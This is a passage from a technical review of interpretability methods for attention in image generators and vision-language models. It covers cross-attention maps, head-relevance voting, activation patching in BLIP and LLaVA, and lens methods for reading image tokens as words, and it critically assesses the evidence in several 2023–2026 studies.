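One of their smaller experiments comes closer to testing faithfulness. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When they replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" and held the attention maps fixed, the shed also turned grey or wooden. So the adjective affected more than the shovel, as the map indicated. But the text encoder mixes information between words before the U-Net receives them, so the vector for "shed" may already have carried some of the meaning of "rusty". The map for "rusty" would miss any influence through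 that vector.

Overlap between two words' maps is also associated with a known failure. Given a prompt like "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often draws only one of the two animals. Across 1,000 two-noun prompts, 72% to 78% of the pictures were correct when the maps overlapped little, compared with 10% to 36% when they overlapped heavily. The overlap may cause the failure, but the failure could equally cause the overlap, because when the picture contains only one animal, the maps for both words are likely to land on it.

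### Assigning concepts to heads by vote

DAAM treats all heads alike. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, measured how strongly each head responds to concepts such as animals, materials or weather. They worked with GPT-4o, a language model, to list 34 concepts, each with ten example words. Their main model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, which makes 128 heads. The procedure is as follows:

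1. Generate a picture in 50 denoising steps. Repeat this for 2,100 prompts, of which 1,000 name an ImageNet class ("A photo of a ...") and 1,100 come from PromptHero, a collection of prompts.
2. At every step and for every head, draw one example word at random for each concept, such as "dog" for animals and "white" for colour.
3. Encode the 34 words and turn them into keys with that head's own learned matrix.
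4. Match the keys against the head's image queries, apply the softmax across the words, and average each word's weight over all locations in the picture.
5. Give one vote to the concept whose word has the highest average.

The example words never enter the prompt, so they don't affect the picture. Each head casts 105,000 votes in all. If $V_{n,h}$ is the number of votes that concept $n$ received from head $h$, the normalised score is

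$$r_{n,h}=128\cdot\frac{V_{n,h}}{\sum_{h'}V_{n,h'}}$$

The 128 scores for one concept form its head relevance vector. They average 1, so a head with a score of 3 matched the concept three times as often as the average head.

The single vote keeps heads with large match scores from dominating, as they would if the weights were added up. Before the softmax, the typical size of the scores is about eight times larger in one head than in another. A head with large scores puts nearly all its weight on one word, while a head with small scores spreads it almost evenly.

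The drawback is that counting votes ignores the margin of each win. If all 34 words tied, each would have a weight of about 0.029. A head adds one vote for "dog" whether the word wins with a weight of 0.031 or 0.9. The normalisation then removes the total number of votes a concept won. Suppose animals get 6,000 votes from one head, 2,000 from another and none from the rest, so those two heads score 96 and 32. A concept that got 60 and 20 votes from the same heads would have the same vector. Averaging over locations probably also favours concepts that fill the frame, such as a background colour, over a small object that a head picks out sharply.

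### Ordered weakening

These weaknesses matter less if the scores predict the effect of altering the heads. Park and colleagues multiplied a head's attention maps by −2 at every time step for the meaningful words in the prompt, but not for the special tokens. They did this to more and more heads, once starting from the most relevant head for a concept and once from the least relevant. If the vector ranks the heads correctly, the concept should disappear early in the first order and late in the second.

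In the copper example, weakening the 11 heads most relevant to materials was enough to make the copper disappear. Starting with the least relevant heads instead, the copper stayed visible until 71 had been weakened. Curves of CLIP similarity, a score for how well a picture matches a word, show the same pattern for nine concepts, with each point based on 30 to 150 pictures.

"Weakening" understates this intervention. A factor of −2 reverses and doubles the word's contribution through that head, which pushes the picture away from the word, whereas a factor of 0 would only remove the contribution. The test therefore resembles steering more than ablation. It shows that interfering with eleven heads is enough to remove copper from the picture, but not whether the model needs those heads to draw copper.

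The gap between the forward and backward curves measures how much the order of the heads matters. Random orders serve as a control because their gap should be near zero on average.

| Gap between the two curves | Relevance order | Random order 1 | Random order 2 | Random order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 6.63 | −1.94 | 5.85 | 1.68 |
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 4.29 | 0.14 | −3.61 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | −5.48 | 8.38 | 2.99 |
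| Image style | 9.46 | −1.81 | −1.89 | 2.20 |
| Colour | 7.33 | −1.83 | −3.39 | 5.33 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 3.02 | 0.19 | −2.91 |
| Average | 10.12 | −0.63 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

The three random orders average 0.62, compared with 10.12 for the relevance order, which ranks first for every concept. If the order made no difference and the concepts were independent, the relevance order would rank first for all six about once in 4,000 tries, so the vectors almost certainly carry some information. The evidence for any one concept is much weaker. Material, the concept in the copper example, has the smallest gap of the six, and one random order came close to matching the relevance order.

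A second intervention uses the vectors to repair misread words. Stable Diffusion tends to draw the plant when the prompt asks for "a vase in lavender color". The fix multiplies the attention maps of the word "lavender" in each head by

$$2\,r_{\text{colour},h}-r_{\text{plants},h}$$

which strengthens heads that score high on colour and weakens or reverses those that score high on plants. Park and colleagues chose ten prompts that the model often misreads and generated ten pictures for each, with and without the fix. By the judgment of 36 raters, the share of misread pictures fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

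The effect is large, but on a narrow set of cases. Seven of the ten prompts ask for a colour that shares its name with a plant or a fruit, and the researchers picked the wanted and unwanted concepts for each prompt by hand. For "a single rusted nut", the fix removed the food but didn't produce a metal nut. Strengthening only the wanted concept failed on some prompts, so part of the improvement comes from suppressing the unwanted one.

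### How far the interventions support the names

A language model helped write the concept list, so the categories could reflect how people sort words more than how Stable Diffusion divides up its work. The interventions partly address this concern, because they show that the vectors also cover words that weren't used to build them. For five of the nine concepts in the weakening test, including animals and materials, none of the test words were on the list that produced the votes. For example, the list included "metal" but not "copper". When Park and colleagues added a 35th concept, tableware, the vectors for the other 34 stayed very similar.

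Adding one category is a weak test, however. Every head's votes must go to concepts on the list, even if the head responds to fur or to whatever is in the foreground. Such a head's votes might go to "animals" only because the list has no closer match, and weakening the head would still remove rabbits and deer from the picture, as expected from the label. A harder test would add "fur" and "foreground object" to the list and check whether the votes still go to "animals".

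It is also unclear how specific the effects are. The animal prompts have the form "photo of a rabbit", with a single object, so heads that help to draw any object could be mistaken for animal heads. Weakening the animal heads while the model draws furniture would test this. Two examples from the larger Stable Diffusion XL come close to such a test. For "a plastic car melting", weakening the heads for physical processes removed the melting before the car, and weakening the heads for vehicles did the reverse. For "a metal chair rusting", weakening the process heads removed the rust before the metal. These examples test whether weakening heads removes the concept they are labeled with before another concept in the same prompt. The single-object curves don't test this, but two prompts are too few to establish the pattern.

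CLIP scores are a doubtful basis for the curves because Stable Diffusion also gets its text vectors from a CLIP encoder, so the generator and the scoring model may share mistakes. The score can also fall simply because the image is badly degraded. Interfering with the same number of heads in reverse or random order controls for this general damage. The misread-word experiment used raters instead of CLIP, and its result makes it hard to dismiss the vectors as an artefact of the scoring. But the raters judged only whether the image showed the right meaning of a word, mostly for colours, so their ratings don't extend to all 34 labels.

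Some of the labels fail. Stable Diffusion XL draws facial expressions correctly, but Park and colleagues found no meaningful difference between weakening the most relevant heads first and weakening the least relevant first. They suggest that the ten example words were too broad. It may also be that no small group of heads handles expressions. The vote would still produce a vector in that case, and only the intervention would show that the vector is meaningless.

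### Averaging only the relevant heads

If some heads track animals better than others, DAAM's map for "monkey" should improve when it uses only those heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 Stable Diffusion v1.4 images of ten kinds of animal. It averaged only the maps from the heads most relevant to animals and compared the results with outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation system.

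| Mean IoU (out of 1) by threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 heads (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant heads | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant heads | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant heads | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant heads | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

With 30 heads and each method at its best threshold, the gain over DAAM is small, about two points out of 100, and depends on the number of heads. With 20 heads, the maps are worse than DAAM's at every threshold, and the researchers chose 30 using the same 100 pictures. The wider gap between the most and least relevant heads is better evidence that the ranking is meaningful.

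Heads matched to "animals" may not be specific to animals, since some heads may have cleaner attention for any object. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) rank heads without using concepts. They treat attention among tokens in one sequence as a random walk from token to token. They give more weight to heads in which the walk stays longer inside one group of tokens, and they report that such heads are more useful for segmentation. One could test whether the "animals" heads are specific by outlining the animals with the 30 heads most relevant to furniture. If those did equally well, the label "animals" would add nothing to the explanation.

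One picture in the 2026 paper supports the label. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" from the animal heads covered only the rodent, the map from the electronics heads covered only the device, and DAAM's map covered both. General sharpness can't explain this result, because the two sets of heads matched the same word to different objects in the same picture. Repeating the test on a few hundred ambiguous prompts would be worthwhile.

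### ConceptAttention: comparing outputs instead of weights

Newer generators such as Flux replace the U-Net with a Transformer, usually called a diffusion Transformer. Its multimodal layers use joint self-attention, with separate learned matrices for prompt tokens and image tokens. The prompt's vectors therefore change from layer to layer and take in information from the picture. A researcher who wants a map for a word outside the prompt can't just add it to the prompt, because that would change the picture.

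Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this with extra tokens for concepts such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". These concept tokens pass through the same learned matrices as the prompt. In each layer they attend to the image patches and to one another, but neither the image nor the prompt attends to them, so the picture stays the same. The method then compares each patch with each concept by the dot product of their attention outputs, the vectors that result once each token has gathered its values:

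$$\phi=\mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$$

Here $o_x$ contains the outputs for the image patches, and $o_c$ contains the outputs for the concepts. An ordinary cross-attention map uses only the match between queries and keys, not the values.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs with outlines drawn by people. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through Flux and averaged the maps from the last ten of 18 layers. The table gives mean IoU and, in brackets, mean average precision, which measures how well the maps rank pixels without a fixed threshold.

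| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (Flux) | 71.04 (90.45) | 76.45 (90.19) | 51.39 |
| Cross-attention maps (Flux) | 59.90 (87.23) | 54.77 (89.08) | 27.04 |
| DAAM (Stable Diffusion XL) | 64.56 (88.79) | 55.95 (88.34) | 10.97 |

In the first two columns, ConceptAttention leads cross-attention by 11 and 22 points of IoU but only 3 and 1 points of average precision. The two kinds of map rank the pixels almost equally well, and much of the difference in IoU appears when each map is cut at its mean value. The DETR comparison had a similar problem with thresholds. The last column is more convincing because each patch is assigned to the concept with the highest score, without a threshold, and ConceptAttention still achieves nearly twice the IoU of the cross-attention maps.

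The cross-attention maps could also be better than this baseline. In *RefAM*, Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues (2025) found that common words such as "a" and "with" absorb surplus attention in diffusion Transformers, mostly from the background. They got sharper maps by adding more such words to the text and then discarding the maps for all these words. The output space's advantage may therefore come partly from avoiding noise that a simple filter can remove.

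Two further experiments by Helbling and colleagues help explain why comparing attention outputs works. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing patches and concepts by their values, before attention mixes them, gives an IoU of only about 30. The output comparison reaches 71, but it falls to 36 if the concept tokens skip attention and to 62 if they attend to the image but not to each other. So the concept token for "dog" matches the dog's patches well only after it has attended to the image. One likely reason is that patches on the dog attend to one another, so their outputs and the concept's output are blends of the same values.

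What a label means depends on the image, because the vector for "dog" is itself a fused representation of the particular dog in the photograph. The vector also depends on the other concepts in the list, much as a head's votes do. The researcher supplied the right class in advance, so the scores show that Flux can locate a dog when given the word, but are weaker evidence that it would identify one unprompted. According to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), the original protocol also gave the model an artificial prompt naming the concepts. Image patches attend to the prompt, so they could have picked up information from those names before the comparison. The paper's version of the benchmark leaves the prompt empty.

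ConceptAttention does not test whether the model uses the information shown in the maps. The concept tokens can't influence the image, so computing the maps doesn't change it, but the tokens can't be used for steering either. The dot product also pools all the heads in a layer, which hides differences between them. *Seg4Diff* (2025) shows that individual heads in a multimodal diffusion Transformer attend to different parts of the same object, most clearly in layer 9.

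*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains a linear probe on each head to predict whether a requested concept is present. If a head has no information about any concept, its probe scores at chance and the head gets no label, whereas the voting procedure would have assigned the head's votes to whichever of the 34 concepts came out slightly ahead.

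## What single cross-attention heads do in BLIP

In the work on image generators, researchers first matched each head to a concept, then weakened heads to test the match. Researchers studying BLIP mostly work in the opposite order, first using activation patching to find which heads affect the answer and then investigating what those heads do.

When BLIP answers a question, its image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors. The text encoder, or question encoder, receives these through cross-attention in each of its 12 layers, and a decoder then generates the answer. The heads that researchers have labelled are in the question encoder's cross-attention.

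### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching needs two inputs that lead to different answers, such as the question "Is this a puppy or a goat?" asked about a photograph of a puppy and then about a photograph of a goat.

1. In the clean run, the model gets the puppy photograph and answers "puppy". The researcher stores its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the same question with the goat photograph and answers "goat".
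3. In the patched run, the model gets the goat photograph again, but the researcher overwrites one state with its stored counterpart from the clean run. This could be the output of a single head at the word "puppy". All later layers then run as usual.

If the answer moves back toward "puppy", the patched state contained something that distinguishes the two runs, and later layers used it.

There are two common ways to measure the shift. Restoration probability is the probability of the clean answer in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The logit difference compares the gap between the two answers' logits in the patched run ($\ell'$) with the gap in the corrupted run ($\ell^*$):

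$$(\ell'_{\text{puppy}}-\ell'_{\text{goat}})-(\ell^*_{\text{puppy}}-\ell^*_{\text{goat}})$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which "puppy" and "goat" are the only possible answers.

| Run | Logit for "puppy" | Logit for "goat" | Gap | Probability of "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Corrupted | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Patched | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

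The logit difference is $-1-(-3)=2$, and the restoration probability is $0.27-0.05=0.22$. The corruption lowered the probability by 0.90, so this one state recovers $0.22/0.90\approx0.24$, or about a quarter, of the loss. The model still answers "goat", which is typical because a single head rarely determines the answer.

The two measures can rank heads differently because the same shift in the gap changes the probability more when the gap is near zero. If another patch moved the gap from −1 to 1, its logit difference would also be 2, but the probability would rise by 0.46.

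### Noise or a second photograph

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, corrupted the picture with noise instead of swapping it. They used questions about colour, which BLIP answers correctly 80% of the time. For each picture, they drew one noise sample from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, and multiplied all 577 image vectors by it. They then restored one vector at a time, each for a single word at a single layer, and averaged the normalised restoration score over 200 questions.

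Only the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder had a clear effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that vision and language might stay separate until the final layers, or that the final layers might override what earlier layers had computed.

BLIP's architecture supports the second explanation. A word's vector restored after layer 5 still passes through six more cross-attention steps, each of which uses the noisy image again. About 70% of the noise multipliers exceed 2 in absolute value, and about 40% are negative. The later steps therefore add large outputs unlike those from a real photograph, which can easily overwhelm the restored state.

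Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, patched the attention and MLP modules separately. When they used noise, only the last MLP stood out. In each BLIP layer, the MLP comes after the cross-attention, so the last MLP is the only one in the question encoder with no cross-attention after it. This probably explains why it stood out from the other MLPs, but not why the last cross-attention module did not stand out, since no other cross-attention follows that module either.

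NOTICE uses semantic image pairs, which are two natural pictures whose descriptions differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. With these pairs, early and middle MLPs matter too. The later layers still receive the wrong picture, but it is a natural one that produces activations of ordinary size.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also argue that the pairs are more reliable because the results they give resemble those from corrupting the text, and because earlier studies of language models found the middle layers important. This is weaker support because it favours a method for confirming what researchers already expected. Each pair also consists of two separate photographs, so pose, lighting and background can change along with the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues partly checked for this by using Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph instead,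 and found similar patterns across BLIP's layers.

### Heads that matter in every dataset

NOTICE compares BLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B on three datasets. SVO-Probes varies the subject, verb or object of a scene. MIT-States varies the state of an object, such as whether a building is modern or ancient. The third contains small grey photographs of facial expressions. Every question offers a right and a wrong option. To corrupt the text instead of the image, the researchers replaced both options with wrong ones from another question.

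The analysis used 500 questions per dataset, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP is right on 66.1% of the face questions and 44.6% of the MIT-States questions, but only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions. Guessing between two options would get half right, so the strict marking, which requires the exact word form, must explain much of the low score. Even so, the SVO-Probes findings apply to a small and possibly unusual share of that dataset's questions.

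Golovanevsky and colleagues call a head universal if, in every dataset, its average logit difference is at least two standard deviations above the mean for all heads. Passing this threshold in a single dataset means little, because about three of BLIP's 144 cross-attention heads would pass it if the values followed a bell curve. The same head is much less likely to pass in all three datasets by chance, and three heads in BLIP do. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L3.H0 means layer 3, head 0.

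| Head | Patching has a large effect when | Function assigned | Attention on objects and states | Attention on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3.H0 | The image or the text changes | Object detection | On the object that the word names | On the mouth |
| L5.H3 | The image changes | Object suppression | Away from the object, onto outlier patches | Away from outlier patches |
| L0.H11 | The text changes | Outlier suppression | Spread evenly, away from outlier patches | The same |

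Outlier patches are places in the image that attract very high attention on average, although they show nothing relevant to the question.

In LLaVA, patching the answer word had almost no effect, with an average logit difference of at most 0.016. The researchers therefore patched the marker that opens the model's turn, where the difference reached 0.4 for some heads. They report that all the heads that matter under both kinds of corruption perform outlier suppression. They conclude that cross-attention links words to image regions, while LLaVA's self-attention does not.

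The paper is inconsistent about which LLaVA heads these are. The text lists seven, including L28.H2. The table has L28.H7 instead and lists L16.H24 twice. The appendix gives the total as six. Six heads appear in both the text and the table: L16.H24, L18.H10, L18.H30, L19.H15, L21.H30 and L31.H27. These six are the better starting point for building on the result, since neither layer-28 head is confirmed.

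### From a head that matters to a head with a name

Patching shows that restoring the output of head L3.H0 affects the model's answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe this head as detecting objects, based on visualizations of its attention. They did not test that description with an intervention, and they acknowledge that attention gives a plausible but not necessarily faithful account of a prediction.

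The two steps give fairly consistent results for L3.H0. It attends to the puppy when the word is "puppy", and restoring its output makes "puppy" more likely. In the face pictures, however, it links "anger" to the mouth, which is not an object the word names. A broader description, such as "attends to the region that helps decide whether the word applies", would cover both cases. Researchers could test either description by measuring how often the head's attention falls inside human-drawn outlines on new images and comparing the result with the other 143 heads.

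The patching results imply that L0.H11's attention depends on the word, which the name "outlier suppression" leaves out. A cross-attention head's output is a weighted average of image values. When only the text changes, those values stay the same, so the output can change only if the weights do. If a head spread its attention evenly for every word, its output would never change, and patching it would have no effect. Patching L0.H11 does have an effect when the text changes, so its weights must vary with the word.

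The word "suppression" is also misleading because each head has its own softmax, so a head that gives an outlier patch little weight does not reduce the weight other heads give it. The name describes how one head's map differs from the average map. Golovanevsky and colleagues go further and say that L0.H11 makes the model more robust by filtering out irrelevant visual information, but neither the patching nor the maps show this.

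L5.H3 attends away from the animal and strongly to outlier patches, yet restoring its output from the puppy photograph helps to bring back the answer "puppy". This would be hard to explain if the outlier patches held nothing useful. They may well hold information about the animal, because the image encoder spreads information between patch positions. In that case, L5.H3 could be collecting a summary of the picture, and "object suppression" would describe nearly the opposite of its role. Patching only the values at the outlier patches would help to test this.

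Something similar may be true of Llama 3.2 Vision, where the summed attention falls on the same positions whatever the text. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* kept only the image features that attracted the most attention in at least one head of the first cross-attention layer. With 41% of its features, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. It scored 72.6 with all of them, 67.0 with a random half, and 71.8 with every second feature. The heavily attended features were therefore more useful as a group than random ones, but keeping every second feature worked just as well on this benchmark. The comparison doesn't test the few strongest outliers separately.

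L5.H3 avoids the outlier patches on faces, but attends to them on the other datasets. Golovanevsky and colleagues treat it as a head with two functions that depend on the input. On that reading, "object suppression" is true for SVO-Probes and MIT-States but false for facial expressions, so the label is wrong unless it is limited to the first two datasets. But one description may fit all three. The faces fill most of the frame, so the outlier patches may lie on the face itself, and a head that always attends away from whatever the word describes would then avoid them. Testing the head on photographs with a small face in a large scene would separate the two explanations.

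The evidence for a contrast between BLIP and LLaVA is weaker than the evidence for the labels given to single heads. The researchers measured attention from the answer word in BLIP but from the turn marker in LLaVA. The LLaVA maps also cover only the image, although LLaVA's heads can attend to the question at the same time. Another twelve LLaVA heads matter only when the image changes, and these seem more likely to detect objects than the heads that also respond to changes in the text.

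### Changing one concept in the picture

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) edited one object, attribute or relation in a picture and left the rest alone, because a pair of separate photographs can't show which difference a head responds to. GPT-4o proposed a substitution (red to green, for example), a segmentation tool outlined the region, and an image editor repainted it. The researchers checked the results by hand and discarded about 10%. They used the edited pictures to patch whole layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, a later relative of BLIP built around a language model.

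To find individual heads, they switched from patching to masking. They replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. A head is positive if masking it lowers this probability on questions the model gets right, and negative if masking it raises the probability on questions the model gets wrong. Masking can therefore also find harmful heads, whereas patching with clean states is used to find states that restore the answer.

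However, the replacement has effects of its own. Each head's output passes through its own part of a learned matrix before it joins the residual stream, so the same coordinate can mean different things in different heads. Averaging across heads may therefore give a vector that no head would produce.

Wang and colleagues then removed the ten most positive or ten most negative heads, or rescaled both groups, and included a random control.

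| Accuracy on yes/no questions (%) | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 84.72 | 87.04 |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.57 | 87.29 |
| Ten positive heads removed | 82.34 | 82.26 |
| Ten negative heads removed | 88.51 | 90.85 |
| Positive heads strengthened, negative heads weakened | 89.48 | 91.65 |

The random control shows that these heads have specific effects, but it is less clear what those effects are. The positive heads mostly differ between questions about objects, attributes and relations, while three of LLaVA's negative heads, all in its last three layers, recur across all three types of question. Wang and colleagues describe the negative heads as introducing misleading signals, and report that they often attend to distracting background.

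A simpler possibility is that some of them push toward "no" whatever the picture shows. Results on POPE, a separate benchmark that asks whether an object is present, give this some support. On questions about popular objects, the edited LLaVA recognised 79.8% of the objects that were present, up from 76.7%, and overall accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.6%. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so the share of absent objects for which it correctly answered "no" must have fallen from about 95% to 93%. The same pattern appears with adversarially chosen objects, but not with random ones. At least part of the improvement seems to come from answering "yes" more often.

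In LLaVA-1.5-7B, too, none of the heads in V-SEAM's lists of shared heads appears among those that NOTICE found. NOTICE patched one token, while V-SEAM masked each head everywhere and used different questions. Readers therefore need to know which test was used when a head is called "important" in LLaVA. Even within V-SEAM, LLaVA's L0.H11 (unrelated to the BLIP head with the same number) is positive for questions about objects and negative for questions about relations, although Wang and colleagues describe the positive and negative groups as mutually exclusive.

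### Decoding what a head writes

All of these functions rest at least partly on attention maps, which omit the values. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, look at a head's output instead. Their method, HeadLens, turns the output into a list of words:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,T(h\,W_O)+c\big)$$

Here $h$ is the head's output, and $W_O$ is the part of the layer's output matrix for that head. $T$ is a learned translator for the layer, and the model itself uses $U$ and $c$ to turn a vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

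Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses joint self-attention. Patching its heads one at a time, using pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots, showed that 43 of the 784 heads clearly affected the count. Heads were sorted into four types. Grounding heads in early layers pick up colour and shape, routing heads in middle layers carry information from the image toward number words, and aggregation heads in late layers collect the answer. Two late "awareness" heads supposedly register whether any object exists and how hard the counting is.

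| Head | Patching effect | Attention on the image | Correct count is the top word | Correct count is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26.H26 | 0.801 | 3% | 55% | 83% |
| L26.H25 | 0.716 | 31% | 77% | 92% |
| L18.H10 | 0.521 | 94% | 3% | 13% |
| L19.H23 | 0.154 | 54% | 14% | 30% |

L26.H26 shows why this is an improvement on attention maps. Its output decodes to the right number of dots more than half the time, and it has the largest patching effect of any head. But it hardly attends to the image, so from its attention map it would seem to have little to do with counting.

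The decoded words need some caution because Che and colleagues trained each translator to predict the model's final answer from the layer's full attention output. When every answer is a number, a translator can learn to produce number words almost regardless of its input, so the correct count is better evidence than number words in general. If counts from one to ten are equally common, a head that always decoded to the same number would be right 10% of the time, and L18.H10's 13% in the top ten is only slightly higher. Its large patching effect must come from information that HeadLens doesn't decode into the correct number.

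The types are also loosely defined. The main text defines routing heads as those whose output decodes to many number words, but the appendix describes them as not directly encoding numbers. L19.H23, the main text's example of a routing head, meets the appendix's numerical thresholds for both routing and aggregation. The "difficulty" label is more speculative because it rests on words such as "unnecessary" for a single dot and "impossible" for larger counts, and the same head also decodes to digits. A direct test would make the dots harder to see while keeping their number fixed.

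The name "counting head" may be too narrow. Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and listed the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks. The counting list overlapped by more than a third with the lists for reasoning-heavy tasks, but hardly at all with the list for naming colours. Many of these heads therefore do something useful for both counting and other tasks.

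### Cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2 Vision

BLIP is small and old by current standards. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested whole cross-attention layers in the larger, newer Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. They kept these layers active in one range of the network and switched off the others, then switched off the layers in that range and kept the others active. The scores are percentages of the full model's performance.

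| Cross-attention layers kept | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All except 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| 15 to 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All except 15 to 65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The last row lacks two of the four multiple-choice benchmarks, so its overall score isn't strictly comparable, but the contrast is far too large to depend on them. The number of layers kept doesn't explain the contrast either, because one layer in five is a cross-attention layer, and the range from 15 to 65 contains about half of them.

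Models can answer many of these questions without seeing the picture, so a score of 39.5 doesn't show that the outer layers contribute much. On the same seven benchmarks, the paper's figures for LLaVA-7B without any image average 52% of its normal score. LLaVA is a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the outer cross-attention layers alone give Llama almost no usable information.

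The overall score above 100 comes entirely from the multiple-choice questions. Switching off the outer layers may remove some interference, or it may just make the model more likely to answer in the expected format. The full model scored 0 on POPE, which isn't part of these averages. A score that low on yes/no questions looks more like a formatting problem than a failure of vision.

In Llama, the picture has its main effect in the middle of the network, and the cross-attention layers after layer 65 are almost unnecessary. Adding noise to BLIP had suggested the opposite pattern there, but the two models differ too much for one result to refute the other. The ablation also treats each layer as a unit, so it doesn't show what individual heads do. The heads in layers 10 to 65 may find objects, read text or collect a general summary of the picture, and labelling them would require the same separate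 evidence as in BLIP.

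## Reading image tokens as words inside a language model

In LLaVA and Gemma 3, image tokens pass through the same layers as words, so at every layer an image token has the same kind of vector as a word. Researchers can look for the words whose vectors are most similar to the image token's and use those words to label its content.

Image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them, so the words found for an image token usually don't depend on the question. This makes those words easier to check than the words found for one of BLIP's text tokens, which change with both the image and the text.

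### Three sets of reference vectors

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, treat three methods as versions of one procedure:

1. Collect a set of descriptions and a reference vector $r_j$ for each one.
2. Compute a similarity score $s_j=f(h,r_j)$ between the image token's vector $h$ and every reference vector.
3. Return the descriptions with the $k$ highest scores.

The embedding lens takes its reference vectors from the matrix that turns each vocabulary entry into an input vector. It scores matches by cosine, the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, uses the output matrix instead. It multiplies $h$ by that matrix, as if the current layer were the last one, and returns the words with the highest logits. HeadLens, from the counting study, ends with the same multiplication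 but applies a trained translator first.

Both lenses have one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, and many entries are fragments of words. LatentLens instead takes its reference vectors from inside the language model. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short captions of image regions through the model without images. They stored the vectors at eight layers, keeping up to 20 for each vocabulary entry. LatentLens also scores matches by cosine similarity, but each match is now a word in a particular caption.

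In the example used to explain the method, the nearest reference vector belongs to "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". The language model reads from left to right, so this vector also reflects the four words before "clocks". The table shows a small version of this example for an image token with the vector $(2, 1, 2)$, whose length is 3. The numbers and the two competitors are invented.

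| Description | Reference vector | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |
| "clocks" in "a shop full of clocks" | (0, 2, 1) | 4 | 0.60 |
| "in" | (6, −3, 6) | 21 | 0.78 |

The tower caption ranks first by cosine similarity. The shop caption scores much lower even though the word, "clocks", is the same in both. A single fixed vector for "clocks" can't capture this difference. The word "in" ranks first by inner product, but only because its vector is three times as long.

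The logit lens has another weakness as a labelling method, because it uses the output matrix, which serves to predict the next word. For a patch of written text that LatentLens labelled "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", which is a plausible continuation but doesn't describe the patch. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) shows patches in late layers that decode to commas, "a" and "in". After a component that the paper attributes to text structure was removed, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". So an uninformative word list doesn't show that a token lacks content. But these are selected examples, and the words describe an edited vector, not the one the model used.

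### How many image tokens are readable

Krojer and colleagues compared the three lenses on 15 models. They built nine of these by pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders, training only the small MLP that connects them on detailed captions. The other six are existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

For each of the nine, they sampled 100 patches from 100 pictures and tested nine layers. GPT-5 judged each token using the picture, with a red box around the token's patch and its eight neighbours, and the five best words from one lens. A fitting word could be concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what the box shows) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fitted.

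Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens passed with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. With LatentLens, the share was 86% for Molmo-7B-D, between 55% and 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% for the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The results for those last two models contradict the abstract's claim that a majority of tokens are interpretable in all the models studied. With the logit lens, the share also depends heavily on depth. In the models built on OLMo, it was below 25% in early layers but 60–80% near the end.

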